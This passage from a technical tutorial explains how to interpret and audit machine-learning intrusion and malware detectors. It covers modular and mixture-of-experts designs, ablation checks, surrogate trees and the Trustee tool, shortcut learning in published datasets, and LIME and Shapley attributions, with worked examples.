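4. A final layer turns this list into a single output. A positive output means that the computer is infected.

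Training adjusts all the layers together using only the label for the computer, so the network has to learn which kinds of server distinguish infected computers from clean ones.

The choice of pooling affects what the network can detect. Suppose one of the 40 numbers is 5 for a single server and 0.1 for 99 others. The maximum is 5, while the average is only about 0.15, so the unusual server stands out only with the maximum. The average is better at showing a general shift, such as a rise in the share of advertising servers. Pevný and Somol found that simple networks with maximum pooling did much worse on later traffic than on their training data, while simple networks with average pooling were more reliable. They suspected that the networks with maximum pooling had learned patterns specific to known malware.

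To explain a verdict, Pevný and Somol delete all the requests to one server, run the network again and note how far the output falls. After trying every server, they remove the one with the largest effect and repeat until the output turns negative. The analyst receives the list of removed servers.

In the published example, the output fell from 4.84 to 2.07, 0.21 and 0.18 as the procedure worked through four sites. An online article confirmed that the first, a podcast's site, had been hacked to distribute malware. The others were a podcast-tracking service, YouTube's address for embedded videos and Wikimedia's image server. A public malware database linked all three to malware samples, but this is weak evidence against YouTube and Wikimedia, which many clean computers also contact. The output was already close to zero when the procedure reached those two.

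Each step reruns the actual detector, so the analyst doesn't have to rely on a simplified copy. But the procedure can fail when several servers provide the same evidence. With maximum pooling, if two servers tie for the highest number, deleting either one leaves the maximum unchanged, so neither appears to matter. A scan causes a similar problem. If engineers built this kind of model for the workstation's flows, deleting one of the 180 destinations would still leave 179, and the analyst might receive a list of a hundred addresses.

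The procedure also assumes that malware only adds requests. *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic* (Pevný and Dědič, 2020) gives a counterexample in which malware disables an antivirus program and so stops its regular updates. Because the procedure works by deleting requests, it cannot reveal that these are missing.

Pevný and Dědič extended the model down to the pieces of a web address, such as folder and file names. In one example, a long numerical file name ending in ".jsp.old" contributed almost 1.0 to the result, a folder called "imagenes" contributed −0.86, and the other three pieces contributed practically nothing. They took the example request from a public collection of artificial traffic to a web shop because privacy restrictions prevented them from publishing company data.

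They also compared their model with a random forest and a neural network that reads addresses character by character. On traffic from more than 500 of Cisco's customers, over 95% of the computers that their model flagged were infected, according to the company's blacklist, compared with less than 50% for each of the other two. Training and test labels came from the same blacklist, which favours models that learn its contents. When Pevný and Dědič withheld some malware families and domains from training, their models still did better than the random forest. The version that used a computer's whole traffic was less robust in this test than the version that scored single addresses, and the researchers could not explain why.

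Both teams expected these explanations to speed up investigations, but neither tested them with analysts. They measured detection, so neither paper is direct evidence that modular output helps operators.

### Weighing several modules with a gate

A mixture of experts combines modules by giving each one a weight that depends on the input. Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced the method in 1991. In its basic form, the output is:

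y = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is the score from module i (an "expert"), and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives to that module. The gate first calculates a raw number zᵢ for each module, then converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, raw numbers of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With these weights, a modular detector might produce the following breakdown for the workstation:

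| Module | Score | Gate weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.665 |
| Unusual logins | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.120 |
| Large data transfers | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.795 |

This is a different model from the one that gave the workstation a score of 0.97, so its engineers would have to choose a new threshold. Suppose they choose 0.75, so the workstation still causes an alert. The table looks like the one for an additive model, but here the weights change from one flow to the next.

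The scanning module contributed 84% of the total, so the analyst can start by asking whether the administrator is running an inventory tool. The login module had little effect on the total, but its score of 0.60 is a reason to check recent logins in case an intruder has her password. The low score for data transfers suggests that no large amount of data has left the machine.

The breakdown does not show how the scanning module produced its score of 0.95 or why the gate assigned those weights. The weights can determine whether the system raises an alert. With weights of 0.2 for scanning, 0.7 for logins and 0.1 for transfers, the same three scores would give 0.19 + 0.42 + 0.01 = 0.62, and the SOC would receive no alert despite the scanning module's score of 0.95. Designers can guard against this by having the system raise an alert whenever any module's score passes that module's own threshold.

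A simpler gate is easier to check. In *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) calculate the gate's raw number for each module, or expert, as a weighted sum of the features, so an engineer can see which measurements favour which module. The experts are fairly simple too. They are shallow decision trees, linear support vector machines (which separate two classes with a weighted sum) and quadratic discriminant models (which fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class). The researchers report accuracy competitive with random forests on general benchmark data, but they did not design the method for security. With 115 features and three experts, the gate alone would have 345 weights to read, plus three constants.

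### A mixture of experts for malware

*A Multi-Task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification, Packing Detection* (Jithin S., Anvin Mariya P. B. and colleagues, 2026) describes a malware system that is much harder to interpret. The system is trained to predict whether a Windows program file is malicious, which malware family it belongs to, and whether it has been packed, meaning compressed or encrypted in a way that hides its code. The main version uses 2,381 measurements of each file, including the functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs.

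The team collected 26,400 malicious files from 20 families and 40,000 benign ones, and kept a fifth of them for testing. They also tested the system on 1,392 malware files that a program had altered without changing their behavior. They compared three designs, each with three experts, and counted a file as correct only if all three answers were right.

| Design | Original files | Altered malware |
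|---|---|---|
| Identical experts, one shared gate | 94.7% | 86.4% |
| Different experts, one shared gate | 94.3% | 85.8% |
| Identical experts, one gate for each question | 96.7% | 93.4% |

Separate gates may help because the questions depend on different evidence. Packing changes the overall structure and randomness of a file, whereas imported functions and text strings are more informative about its family. With a shared gate, training for one question can make the weights worse for another. However, when the input was the first 1,024 raw bytes of each file instead of the measurements, separate gates had the lowest result of the three designs, at 94.8%. The experiments compared these designs only with each other, so they do not show whether an ordinary single network would have done worse.

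The most accurate design could not give an analyst a breakdown like the workstation's. Each of its experts produces a list of 128 numbers instead of a score. The gate for each question blends the three lists, and a further network turns the blend into an answer. The gate weights are available, so an analyst might learn that expert 2 received a weight of 0.8 for the family question, but expert 2 has no name and gives no verdict of its own. Jithin S. and colleagues leave explaining why the gates select particular experts to future work.

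Researchers have used a similar arrangement in automated defenders that respond to attacks on simulated networks. A top policy picks a sub-policy with a name such as "investigate" or "recover", and the sub-policy picks the action. The operator can tell from the name what kind of response is under way, but not why the top policy chose it.

### Whether separate modules have separate functions

The scanning module in a mixture of experts may not specialise in scanning, because nothing in the formula guarantees it. Developers can train the module separately on labelled scans, so that its name at least describes its training. If they train all the experts and the gate together, they have to find out afterwards what each expert has learned.

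The loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, strongly affects this. Jithin S. and colleagues considered three loss functions from the original 1991 work. In the table, d is the correct answer, pᵢ is the gate's weight for an expert and oᵢ is that expert's output.

| Loss | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)² | Experts can cancel out each other's mistakes |
| Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)² | Each expert with a sizeable weight has to be right by itself |
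| −log Σ pᵢ exp(−(d − oᵢ)²) | Experts compete, and the most accurate one tends to take over |

Suppose the correct answer is 1, and two experts with equal weights give 1.5 and 0.5. Their average is exactly 1, so the loss in the first row is zero and training doesn't change either expert. The loss in the second row is 0.25, because each expert is wrong by 0.5. An analyst who wants to read module scores one by one should therefore ask which loss the developers used.

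Chatterjee and colleagues' method shows how specialisation develops. In each round of training, they estimate each expert's share of responsibility for an example. They multiply the gate's weight for the expert by the probability that the expert gave to the correct answer, then divide by the sum of these products across all experts. If the workstation's alert is a real attack, the scanning module's share is 0.665 / 0.795, or 84%. That module then learns more from the example than the others do, and the gate shifts towards it. If the gate adopted the new shares exactly and the experts' probabilities stayed the same, the scanning module's share would rise to 90% in the next round.

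Training a detector to divide examples among its modules is useful if scans go to one module and odd logins to another. But the same training can send almost everything to a single module. A module that does slightly better at the start gets more examples, improves faster and then gets still more. A three-module detector may be accurate even though two of its modules do practically nothing.

Engineers can check whether a detector relies on too few of its modules by calculating 1 / Σ gᵢ², where gᵢ is module i's gate weight averaged over many flows. Equal use of three modules gives 3, while average weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.04, so the detector effectively has one module. They should calculate this for each kind of attack as well as for all traffic, because benign flows are numerous enough to dominate the overall average. Designers often add a penalty for uneven use during training,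 which keeps every module in use, but the modules may still divide the work in a way that makes no sense to an analyst.

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie generated artificial data from known rules, so they could compare the modules a network used with the rule behind each example. Modules that matched the rules brought real benefits, but networks that had to learn the division themselves fell short of that ideal. Security data is less favourable, because nobody knows the true rules and a single intrusion may involve several techniques.

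The malware system offers weaker evidence. Jithin S. and colleagues base their argument that its experts specialise on t-SNE plots, which place similar items close together, because files form tight, separate clusters in them. The clusters suggest that the network separates malware families well, but they do not show what any one expert contributes, and a good single network could produce similar plots. When the team added altered files to the training data for the design with different experts, between 4.1% and 12.3% of the original test files had at least one wrong answer, depending on the random starting point. Training this sensitive may also divide the work differently each time, so engineers should check that the modules' names still fit whenever they retrain a detector.

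Researchers can also search for separate functions inside a network that nobody has divided into modules. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues used masks that keep some of a trained network's weights and remove others to find the weights that a particular function needs. Engineers could use the same method on a modular detector to look for the weights needed to recognise scans. If many of those weights were outside the scanning module, the module's name would be misleading.

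### Scores that carry hidden information

A module trained for one purpose can also pass on other information. This problem is best known from concept models, in which a neural network scores named concepts and a predictor uses only those scores. For example, a model might score "scanning" and "unusual login" to decide whether a network flow is malicious. The analyst assumes that the decision depends only on those two concepts.

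Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that this assumption can be wrong. Concept scores are usually decimals, and when the two networks train together, the decimals can carry extra information that helps the final prediction. In a SOC, an analyst would read scores of 0.95 and 0.91 both as "probably scanning", but the detector might have learned to use the small difference to indicate which office the traffic came from. That would be a shortcut if most of the attacks in the training data happened in one office. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the obvious remedies did not fully solve the problem.

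Engineers can test the scanning module by trying to predict the office from its score, using only confirmed scans. If this works much better than chance, the score contains information beyond whether a scan occurred, though offices may also experience different kinds of scan. Engineers can also round every module score to yes or no and measure detection again. A large fall shows that the final decision depends on the exact scores, but some of the lost information may simply be about confidence.

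### Three checks for each module

Switching a module off is the most direct way to check what it does, but engineers have to decide what to put in its place. If they replace the scanning module's 0.95 with zero and keep the gate weights, the workstation's score falls to 0.13. If they remove the module and rescale the other two weights to add up to 1, the score falls to 0.13 / 0.3, or 0.43. Neither version would raise an alert, but for other flows the two methods could lead to different conclusions. Engineers can also replace the module's score with its average on benign traffic, which keeps the input to later modules within its normal range.

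One alert says little about what a module does in general, so engineers should repeat the check on a labelled test set. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Attack in the test set | All modules on | Scanning off | Logins off | Transfers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 92% | 15% | 91% | 92% |
| Password guessing | 90% | 88% | 30% | 90% |
| Data theft | 85% | 41% | 84% | 62% |

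The first two rows support the names of the modules. The third row does not, because the detector misses more data theft with the scanning module off than with the large-transfer module off. The thieves in the test data may have scanned the network first, which would make scanning reasonable evidence of theft, or the module may have learned an accidental pattern in the dataset. In either case, an analyst who sees "scanning" on such an alert could look for the wrong thing. If switching off a module changes nothing, that module may be useless, or another module may provide the same information. Engineers can distinguish these cases by switching off both modules.

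A second check is to swap a module's input. Engineers give the scanning module the measurements from an ordinary workstation and leave the rest of the alert unchanged, and the score should fall sharply. They then do the reverse, putting the scan's measurements into an otherwise ordinary record, which should bring the high score back. The gate may use the same measurements, so it is best to hold its weights fixed in the first run and let them change in a second. Swaps can create impossible records, such as 180 destinations contacted over three connections, so engineers have to change related measurements together.

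The remaining check compares a module's behaviour with its label. Pevný and Somol looked at the traffic that produced the highest outputs from individual neurons in their model's first layer. Some neurons responded to encrypted connections that used a bare numerical address, others to machine-generated names on hosting sites or to data hidden in long web addresses. They suggest that an administrator could label the neurons and add the labels to later alerts, but warn that single neurons would be poor detectors.

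The highest scores show only part of a module's behaviour, so an engineer should also look at middling scores and at clear examples of the attack that scored low. The reliability of labels can also vary widely. Pevný and Dědič's model assigned the right type to 99.5% of computers with potentially unwanted programs, but to only 41.7% of those affected by money scams and 11.9% of those affected by spam tracking. A SOC could show analysts the label for potentially unwanted programs and withhold the one for spam tracking.

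### Attacks that no single module can detect

Some attacks can be detected only by combining several kinds of evidence. Pevný and Dědič give the example of adware that downloads large numbers of advertisements from legitimate services. Each request looks normal, so a module that scores single requests would not flag any of them. Their model can detect the change in the mix of servers, but it does not account for the order of events or any interaction between sites, so it could not use the fact that a strange login came just before a large upload.

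A mixture of experts has a stricter limit. Because the gate weights add up to 1, the total cannot exceed the highest module score. If all three modules give 0.60, the total is 0.60 whatever the weights are, and the flow stays below the threshold of 0.75. Yet several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose one flow in 10,000 is malicious, and each of three independent signs is 20 times as common in attacks as in benign traffic. A flow with one sign has about a 0.2% chance of being malicious, but a flow with all three has about a 44% chance, because together the signs multiply the odds by 8,000.

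Designers can add a component that takes all the module scores and learns how they interact, as Kitsune's final autoencoder does. This detects some of the missed attacks, but the analyst loses the simple table of contributions.

### How misses and false alarms add up

In a detector divided by stage, an attack has to pass every stage to reach the analyst. If each of three stages passes 95% of attacks and their errors are independent, the share that gets through is:

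0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or about 86%

On a day with 100 malicious flows, three stages that each pass 95% of them to the next step would lose about 14 if their errors are independent, compared with five for a single stage. That is close to the worst case of 15, which occurs when no two stages miss the same flow. The loss stays at five only if all the stages miss the same flows. To pass 95% overall with independent errors, each stage would need to pass about 98.3%.

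Stages are still attractive because they also multiply the reduction in false alarms. If each of three independent stages passes on 10% of benign flows, only 0.1% reach the analyst. When modules run side by side and any of them can raise an alert, an attack has several chances of being detected, but the false alarms add up. If one module produces the 1,000 false alerts a day calculated earlier, five such modules that make different mistakes produce about 5,000.

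An early filter can also make later results look better than they are. The Cisco system that supplied Pevný and Dědič's data had already discarded all but the most suspicious 7% of the traffic, so their model's count of missed attacks excluded any in the discarded traffic. Checking a random sample of discarded flows is unlikely to help, because attacks are so rare. If a filter discards 930,000 flows and five are malicious, a sample of 1,000 has about a one in 200 chance of containing a malicious flow. Engineers will learn more by replaying known attacks through the whole detector and recording which stage drops each missed attack.

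## Auditing the whole model before it is used

Switching off a module shows what it contributes, but a team also needs to know what the whole detector has learned before analysts receive its alerts. A high test score is not enough to show this. Test flows usually come from the same recordings as the training flows, so a shortcut that works on one set also works on the other. Finding shortcuts is the model builders' job, but only 22.3% of the work that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed was meant to help them.

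### Fitting a tree to the detector's answers

An auditor can study a complex detector by training a decision tree as its surrogate. Suppose a 500-tree detector flags 100 of 10,000 sampled flows.

1. **Query the detector.** Run all 10,000 flows through it and record the answers. The true labels play no part, because the aim is to learn what the detector does, right or wrong.
2. **Fit a tree.** Train a decision tree to predict those answers from the same features.
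3. **Prune it.** Remove branches until a person can read what remains.
4. **Measure agreement.** Compare the tree's answers with the detector's, preferably on flows that the tree has not seen. This is the tree's fidelity.
5. **Read the main branches with a domain expert.** The expert should know both the network and how the team recorded the data.

The pruned tree might flag flows under two rules (the figures are invented):

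| Rule in the tree | Flows the tree flags | Of these, flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 destinations, and over half of connections without a reply | 55 | 50 |
| Otherwise, source port below 1,100 | 45 | 30 |

The rule about destinations describes scanning. The rule about source ports has no obvious connection to attacks, so the expert should check which machines in the training data used those ports.

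### When 99% agreement means nothing

Percent agreement is a poor measure of fidelity when the detector flags few flows. A tree that labels every flow benign agrees with this detector on 9,900 of the 10,000 flows, or 99%, but explains none of its alerts. The two-rule tree's agreement is only slightly higher, at 99.6%. It disagrees with the detector on 40 flows, 20 that only the tree flags and 20 that only the detector flags.

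The F1 score for flagged flows avoids this trap because it ignores the flows that both models call benign:

F1 = 2 × both flag / (2 × both flag + only the tree flags + only the detector flags)

| Tree | Agreement | Detector's alerts copied | F1 for flagged flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 99.0% | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Two rules | 99.6% | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |

Software often reports F1 averaged over both classes. The tree that always answers "benign" scores 0.985 if the average weights each class by its number of flows, but only about 0.50 if it weights the classes equally.

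Another solution is to test the tree on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged flows, so that a tree that always answers "benign" agrees with the detector only 50% of the time. The auditor then has to convert the result back to the proportions in normal traffic. If the detector flags 100 flows and leaves 9,900 unflagged, a tree that wrongly flags 1% of the unflagged flows would add 99 to the detector's 100.

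For a detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no, the usual measure is R². It equals 1 when the tree reproduces every score and 0 when the tree does no better than always predicting the average score.

### How Trustee builds its tree

A single surrogate tree depends heavily on the flows used to fit it. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, describe a tool called Trustee that builds many trees and returns one. It needs only the detector's answers, so it works with any type of model. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

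1. Trustee labels the training data with the detector's own answers.
2. It draws a random 30% of this data, fits a tree to part of the sample and tests the tree on the rest.
3. It finds the test cases where the tree and the detector disagree. It adds these to the data again with the detector's answers, so that later samples contain more of them.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 50 trees, then keeps the one with the highest fidelity.
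5. It prunes this tree to the ten branches that cover the most cases.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 ten times, which gives ten pruned trees. It returns the one that agrees most often with the other nine.

The last step matters because a single run can produce a misleading tree. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on one detector without that step, a few of the trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

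Pruning a tree by the number of cases may leave out the behaviour that matters most. In the example of 10,000 flows, 9,900 are unflagged, so the largest branches may all describe benign traffic. Trustee assumes balanced data for this reason. An auditor can also rank the branches that lead to alerts separately, then review the alerts that no remaining branch explains.

### Shortcuts in published detectors

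Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee to re-examine seven published models and described four in detail. One classifies traffic by whether it passed through a virtual private network (VPN), and the other three detect attacks.

| Model | Original result | What the tree pointed to | Result of a follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for VPN traffic | F1 of 0.955 | Three bytes near the start of each record | F1 of 0.398 after altering the first 128 bytes |
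| Random forest for 13 attacks, including Heartbleed | F1 of 1.00 on Heartbleed | Size of the server's largest reply | None of 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks detected |
| nPrintML, which reads single bits of packets | F1 of 0.999 | The packet's time-to-live field | Average F1 of 0.282 on a campus network |
| Kitsune on the Mirai infection | Attack scores up to 14, against at most 6.9 for benign traffic | Number of packets sent | Attack scores within the benign range after slowing the attack |

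The VPN model read the first 784 bytes of each session, and a decision tree with three comparisons reproduced all its decisions on the test data. The ordinary traffic had Ethernet headers, which carry hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN traffic did not. Byte 49 was therefore part of a hardware address in the ordinary traffic and a protocol number in most of the VPN traffic, and the tree used this accidental difference to separate the classes.

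Even this perfect copy did not fully describe the model. According to the tree, changing the three bytes should have made the model misclassify every VPN session. When Jacobs and colleagues changed them, the F1 score stayed at 0.955 because other bytes in the headers gave the same information. The model's performance fell to about that of a coin toss only after they altered the first 128 bytes. A surrogate can agree with a model on every ordinary case and still depend on different inputs, which supports Rudin's warning about explanations that predict correctly for the wrong reasons.

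The random forest posed the opposite problem, because its surrogate tree was faithful but, with 899 nodes, too large to read. Pruned to three branches, the tree identified Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak its memory, by the size of the server's replies, which is a plausible sign of the attack. But in the training recordings, each Heartbleed connection also stayed open between requests, which made it unusually long. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with replies of similar size but closed the connection after each request. The forest would have caught these attacks if it followed the tree's rule, but it missed all of them.

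Jacobs and colleagues argue that an incomplete tree is still useful, because one confirmed fault is enough to show that a model is unreliable. But an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in ten branches has not shown that the model is sound.

With nPrintML, the fault lay in how the creators of the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset had arranged their network. The attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside, so the model could tell them apart by time-to-live, a counter that starts at a value set by the operating system and falls by one at each router. The researchers removed this field and then others, retraining each time, until only the bits for certain TCP settings remained, and the F1 score was still 0.990.

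On the campus network, nPrintML detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of the port scans. The campus labels came from Suricata, a rule-based detection system, and some were probably wrong, but label errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Ables and colleagues also used CIC-IDS-2017 to compare readable maps with neural networks. Their models may not have learned the same shortcuts, but small differences in accuracy on this dataset deserve little weight.

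An auditor can mistake a plausible rule for a sound one, as the example of Kitsune, the detector made of small autoencoders, shows. Its surrogate relied on how many packets a device had recently sent. Mirai does flood networks, so an expert might well have approved the rule. But the recorded attack produced about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic, and when Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the infected devices' requests, Kitsune's scores fell to ordinary levels. They point out that this does not make Kitsune unfit to detect other attacks.

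An auditor can guard against this mistake by turning each rule into a prediction before testing it. If the detector follows the rule about 100 destinations for the workstation, it should miss a scan of 60 destinations and raise an alert for an administrator's inventory tool. Engineers can produce both kinds of traffic and check whether it does.

### How common the problem is

Jacobs and colleagues could only examine models with public code and data, and they do not claim that their seven cases are representative. A broader review, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common faults and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% had to some degree let information from the test data, or from the future,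 influence training.

The reviewers found shortcuts clearly present in 20% of the 30 papers. The true share may be higher, because they gave papers the benefit of the doubt and often could not tell whether shortcuts were present when a paper had not tried to explain its model. The papers were not a random sample.

Arp and colleagues also measured how much a shortcut can inflate a result. They trained an Android malware detector on benign apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, a mixture that can easily arise when researchers use large public collections. It detected 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when both kinds of app came from Google Play. Accuracy fell much less, from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

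A simple baseline can expose such problems without a surrogate. On the Mirai recording, Arp and colleagues raised an alert whenever the number of packets in ten seconds fell outside its normal range. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets, while Kitsune detected 88.2%.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits show that the problem persists. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) examined a new dataset of 3.6 million flows from connected devices. In six of its seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack flows came from one machine. The dataset's creators also recorded each type of attack in a separate period.

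Roy and Minu trained a boosted-tree model with and without recording times and tested it on whole recordings withheld from training. From only the flows' behaviour, such as their size and timing, the model detected 35.7% of ARP spoofing, in which an attacker secretly relays traffic between two machines. With recording times added, it detected 99.5%. Testing on withheld recordings did not expose the model's reliance on recording times because all the recordings of an attack came from the same period.

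The hardest attack to detect was DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through ordinary-looking address lookups. The model found 27.8% of these flows when it had most of the features and none when it had only behavioural ones. Roy and Minu attribute the drop to removing the attacker's address, but they removed port numbers and application details at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

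Older datasets remain in use despite their known faults. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) analyses the VPN dataset that Jacobs and colleagues criticised four years earlier, which it describes as still widely adopted. It found that transport-layer identifiers, such as port numbers, reveal much about the class by themselves. A survey, *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), found wrong timestamps, mislabelled attacks and errors from the software that calculates features. Most of the datasets came with no discussion of their limitations.

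Some researchers now look for shortcuts in the data before training any model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that Trustee's findings depend on the particular model and explanation method. Their tool, BiasSeeker, ranks every packet field by how much it reveals about the label:

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H₁, H₂) − E)

Here I is the information that the field and the label share, E is the amount expected by chance, and H₁ and H₂ measure how varied the field and the label are. A result near 0 means the field reveals almost nothing about the label, and 1 means it determines the label. An expert then decides which of the highest-scoring fields have no real connection with the class. Wang and colleagues applied the method to 19 public datasets, including several of malware traffic.

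This search can reveal a shortcut that one model did not learn but the next might. However, it checks fields one at a time. Suppose attacks come from office A in the morning and office B in the afternoon, while benign traffic does the reverse. Neither the office nor the time predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. A surrogate tree could find this combination if the detector had learned it, so the two methods work best together.

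These recent audits all concern network traffic, so they are weaker evidence about detectors that read program files. None repeats the count by Arp and colleagues, and it is unclear whether shortcuts have become less common in published research.

### Repairing the detector

Deleting the feature behind a shortcut may fail because a model with many inputs can often use a substitute, as the results for nPrintML show. In *In Search of netUnicorn*, Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared deletion with recording better data. They trained four types of model to detect password guessing on a university network and tested them on machines rented from several cloud providers.

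| Training data | F1 on the university network | F1 on the cloud machines | Main feature in Trustee's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 | Time-to-live |
| More varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 | Amount of data the server was ready to receive |
| Slower attacks and more varied benign traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 | Average size of the data sent |

In the original recording, almost all the benign machines had the same time-to-live value, so the models classified traffic with any other value as an attack. Most errors on the cloud machines were therefore false alarms. Fixing this exposed a second shortcut, and the models worked about equally well on both networks only after another round of recording.

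Deleting the suspect feature instead gave F1 scores of 0.55 to 0.87 after the first audit and 0.58 to 0.91 after the second. Deletion helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Doubling the amount of original data did not help and gave F1 scores of 0.51 to 0.57.

The final scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Beltiukov and colleagues used the poor results on the cloud machines as evidence that a feature was a shortcut, so those machines were no longer an independent test. They also used their own programs to generate the traffic on both networks. When they switched to a different password-guessing tool, the scores fell to between 0.81 and 0.87, then recovered to at least 0.91 once the training data included both tools.

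A team that finds a shortcut in its own detector can follow a similar procedure:

1. **Find the cause.** Trace the suspicious rule to the way somebody collected or labelled the data. A feature that is a shortcut on one network may be a valid signal on another, so decide where the detector has to work.
2. **Repair the data.** Record attacks and benign traffic on the same machines, over the same period and with several tools.
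3. **Remove the feature if new recordings are impossible.** Also remove others that carry the same information. Addresses and absolute times are the usual candidates.
4. **Retrain and audit again.** Fit a new surrogate tree, because the model may have found another shortcut.
5. **Test on a network that played no part in the earlier steps.** Report the detection rate for each attack separately, since an average can hide one that the detector always misses.

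Removing features that a detector should not rely on can lower its test scores. Without addresses, ports and application details, none of Roy and Minu's four models detected any DNS beaconing. They suggest combining many flows over time, because a single lookup looks the same whether malware or a browser sent it, but they did not test this. Until a team has such features, it should record DNS beaconing as an attack the detector cannot find and defend against it by other means.

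## Explaining a single alert

An audit covers the whole detector before a SOC uses it. Once the detector is running, an analyst wants to know why it flagged a particular machine or flow. Most post-hoc methods alter the record, rerun the detector and measure how the score changes. They differ in which alterations they make and how they summarise the results.

Suppose a simplified detector for the workstation uses only two features, the number of destinations and the median connection duration. An engineer runs it four times, either keeping the workstation's own values or substituting values from ordinary office traffic (the figures are invented):

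| Many destinations | Short connections | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

The last row is the alert. An attribution has to divide the rise of 0.85 between the two features.

### Fitting a linear model near the alert

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which trains a small surrogate model for one alert instead of for the whole detector. LIME needs only outputs from the detector, so it works with any type of model. It takes the alert's record and a limit, K, on the length of the explanation.

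1. **Describe the alert in parts that a person understands.** These can be features, words or groups of connections. Each part can be on or off.
2. **Create variations.** Switch off random parts, typically several thousand times, and have the detector score each result.
3. **Weight the variations.** One that resembles the alert counts for more. The weight is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from the alert and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
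4. **Fit a linear model.** Select the K most useful parts, then choose coefficients that minimise the weighted squared difference between the linear model's scores and the detector's.
5. **Show the coefficients.** A positive one means that the part raised the score.

For the workstation, suppose the alert itself has a weight of 1, each record with one part switched off has 0.5, and the record with both off has 0.25. The best linear model is:

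score ≈ −0.194 + 0.617 × (many destinations) + 0.417 × (short connections)

The explanation therefore gives destinations a weight of 0.617 and short connections a weight of 0.417. The linear model scores the alert at about 0.84 instead of 0.90, and it gives ordinary traffic an impossible score below zero. These errors arise because the model only adds the two features' separate effects, while the features raise the score much more when they occur together.

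The engineer's choice of σ also affects the coefficients. If a different σ made the weights 0.1 and 0.01 instead of 0.5 and 0.25, the coefficients would be 0.75 and 0.55 for the same alert and detector.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly even close to the alert, and suggest measuring the fit on the variations and showing it to the user. They also warn that the chosen parts may not be able to express the real reason. In their example, no single patch of an image can explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". Similarly, if the parts are individual connections, LIME cannot show that the connections came at suspiciously regular intervals.

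### Dividing the score with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a detector, the method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order. The share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The term f(S) is the score when the detector receives only the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

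Two features have only two possible orders:

| Order | Rise from destinations | Rise from short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations first | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Short connections first | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.325 |

The shares add up to exactly 0.85. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties:

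- The shares and the starting score add up to the detector's score.
- A missing feature gets no share.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first property, which is why its linear model gave 0.84.

Even with these properties, an analyst can misread the shares. A high number of destinations alone raises the score by 0.25, and short connections alone raise it by 0.05. Having both adds another 0.55. The Shapley calculation splits this joint effect equally, adding 0.275 to each feature's share, so the final shares do not show that the features interact.

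A very different detector could have the same shares:

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Many destinations only | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| Short connections only | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley shares | 0.525 and 0.325 | 0.525 and 0.325 |

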